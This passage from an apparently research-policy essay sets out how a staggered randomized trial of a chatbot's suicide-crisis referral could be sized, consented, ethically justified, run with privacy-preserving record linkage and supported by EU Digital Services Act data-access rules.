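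A staggered launch requires more survey answers. The company can't compare the two versions in months 1 and 5, and in months 2 and 4 three times as many people have one version as the other. If people entered at a steady rate, the company would need about 3,070 answers in each of the three middle months, or 9,200 in all, compared with 7,700 for two equal groups. Hargreaves and colleagues caution that standard formulas don't fit trials in which whole clinics or towns switch together. The 9,200 figure assumes that the company assigns each user to a group separately, which is easy with software.

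Outside researchers could run a trial of this size, since the second Penda trial was about as large. Finding thousands of people with suicidal thoughts would be harder, but researchers could recruit through clinics and give each participant a chatbot that makes one of the two referrals.

A study of deaths would be too large for almost any outside team, and it fits poorly with a staggered launch. Everyone would have the new referral by month 5, so the company would have to keep some participants on the old version for much longer to compare deaths over a year. If it compared deaths in only a single month, it would need about 4.2 million people per group, assuming deaths were spread evenly over the year. Following the same people through both versions wouldn't solve the problem either. Brown and Lilford point out that anyone who dies in the first phase can't die in the second, so the new version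 would look safer than it is.

A company of OpenAI's size might recruit 700,000 participants if a large share of its suicidal users agreed to take part. Otherwise, researchers would need national death registers, probably from several countries, and a way to match them with records of chatbot use.

### Asking people before a crisis

Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts is in no state to study a consent form, so the company should ask adults for consent earlier, for example when they open an account or nominate a trusted contact. It should ask separately about the survey and about health records. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* notes that people who aren't suicidal when they join a study may become so within weeks or even days. Asking in advance could therefore bring in people who never expected to need a referral. The study would still miss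 many people who hide their distress, and its results might not apply to them.

Ethics committees may hesitate to approve such a test. *Ethical issues and practical barriers in internet-based suicide prevention research* identified 18 studies of online programs for people at risk and surveyed 15 of the researchers. Half had trouble getting ethics approval. None had seen harm they attributed to their program, but the experience of 15 researchers can't rule out rare harm. The researchers also found it difficult to manage risk online. The company would have to decide in advance who responds, and how fast, when a survey answer suggests that someone is in danger.

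### Making some people wait

The old version is also a referral, so everyone in this trial would get one. Researchers studying people at much higher risk have also treated every participant. *Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality (CAMS) compared to enhanced treatment* describes a German trial that randomly assigned suicidal hospital patients to one of two active treatments. Patients in both groups had twice as many therapy sessions as others on the ward.

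Delay also has a precedent. In a trial described in *The effectiveness of a suicide prevention app for indigenous Australian youths*, the comparison group waited six weeks for the app. But the trial's participants had suicidal thoughts without active intent to act on them, so it's a weaker precedent for people in immediate danger.

A company that could switch on the new referral for everyone tonight would find it harder to justify a delay than a health service that can't train all its staff at once. Hargreaves and colleagues argue that only genuine uncertainty about the benefit can justify a delay whose main purpose is research. The new referral's benefit is genuinely uncertain, because the Koko trial gave only weak evidence and an extra question from the chatbot could deter a user who would have called the number right away.

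With 3,070 participants a month, about 7,700 would get the old version over the five months. Compared with giving the new version to all participants at once, this slow launch would mean about 150 fewer people seek help if the new version works as hoped, or about 150 more if it reduces help-seeking by two percentage points. An independent committee should check the results each month and stop the rollout if the new version is clearly doing worse.

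### Who should run the study and hold the data

In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, describe how the company evaluates health AI. They think complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring a product after release, and write that monitoring should "ideally, and in the long term" extend to health outcomes. But they warn that data silos, where organizations keep their data to themselves, may limit this. They leave the privacy, technical and organizational problems for many parties to solve together.

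A trial could get around the silos without giving any one organization the whole picture. A university team should design the study, publish its plan in advance and do the analysis. The company would carry out the random assignment, and a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, would match the records, where the law allows it:

1. The company gives each participant a random code. It sends the codes and identifying details of everyone who consented to the third party, including people who never mentioned suicide, so that being on the list reveals nothing about a person's state of mind.
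2. The third party finds the participants' health records and gives the researchers the codes and outcomes, without names.
3. The company gives the researchers the codes of the people who entered the study, with the date and the version each one received.
4. The researchers compare the groups on a secure system and release only totals.

The company would never learn which of its users went to the hospital, and the researchers would not need to read any conversations. Some privacy risk would remain, because a rare combination of dates and diagnoses can identify a person even without a name.

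Public funding would make the study more independent than the first Penda study or the outside analyses of Claude conversations, which AI companies paid for. If the company pays, it should give up the right to delay or edit the results. Before the study starts, the company should also state how it will respond to each possible result, such as by restoring the old referral if the new one leads fewer people to seek help. It should send the monthly totals to the team that can change the feature.

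### Legal routes to a company's data

The plan described so far depends on a willing company, but the EU's Digital Services Act provides a partial alternative. Its Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under these rules on August 31, 2026, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). ChatGPT's obligations start in January 2027.

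The research must concern risks such as serious harm to mental well-being, or the measures a company takes against them. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers must also belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and make their results available free of charge. The regulator in the country where the company is established then has 80 working days, about four months, to decide whether to request the data on their behalf, and can take longer if it gives reasons.

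The detailed rules suit this purpose well. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) gives A/B test results as an example of data that researchers can request. It allows researchers to use sensitive personal data if they have a legal basis, and it allows for secure systems run by a third party. It also aims to let researchers combine a company's data with other sources. A company can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds.

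But Article 40 covers only data that a company already holds. Researchers could use it to obtain the results of a referral trial, but not to make a company run one. It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT Article 40 covers, because the EU designated the product as a search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation doesn't extend to the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating that function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Conversations about suicide mostly take place in the chat function, so researchers' access to the trial's results depends on whether Article 40 covers it.

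Researchers who helped shape the access process reported in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) that significant barriers remained in practice. Voluntary access is even less secure. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies may also need some legal protection before they open their data, because disclosures could expose them to liability. That protection should cover sharing the data but not the harm itself, or it would leave injured users worse off.

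### Missing answers, other chatbots and new models

If only 41% of participants answer the survey, as in the Koko trial, the company would have to invite about 22,000 people in the three middle months to get 9,200 answers. Inviting more people won't remove the bias if those who answer differ from those who don't. The researchers could choose a few hundred non-responders at random, phone them, and use their answers to estimate what the rest would have said. The crisis line could also count contacts that arrive through each version's link, which needs no survey but misses anyone who dials the number directly.

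Some users will move their conversation to another chatbot. The researchers should still count them in their original group, because they may have left out of annoyance with the new referral. But switching weakens the measured effect. If a quarter of the people offered the new referral leave before it can help them, the expected gain falls from 2 points to 1.5, and a trial with two equal groups would need about 6,700 people in each instead of 3,800. Health records have an advantage here because they cover people whichever chatbot they use.

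The company may also replace its model halfway through the test. If it does so for all groups on the same day, people with the old and new referrals will still be using the same model at any given time, so the comparison remains fair. The researchers can then check whether the new referral's effect changed after that date, though each half of the data would support only a rough estimate. The company could also release the next change to the referral in random order, so that it always has a recent comparison.
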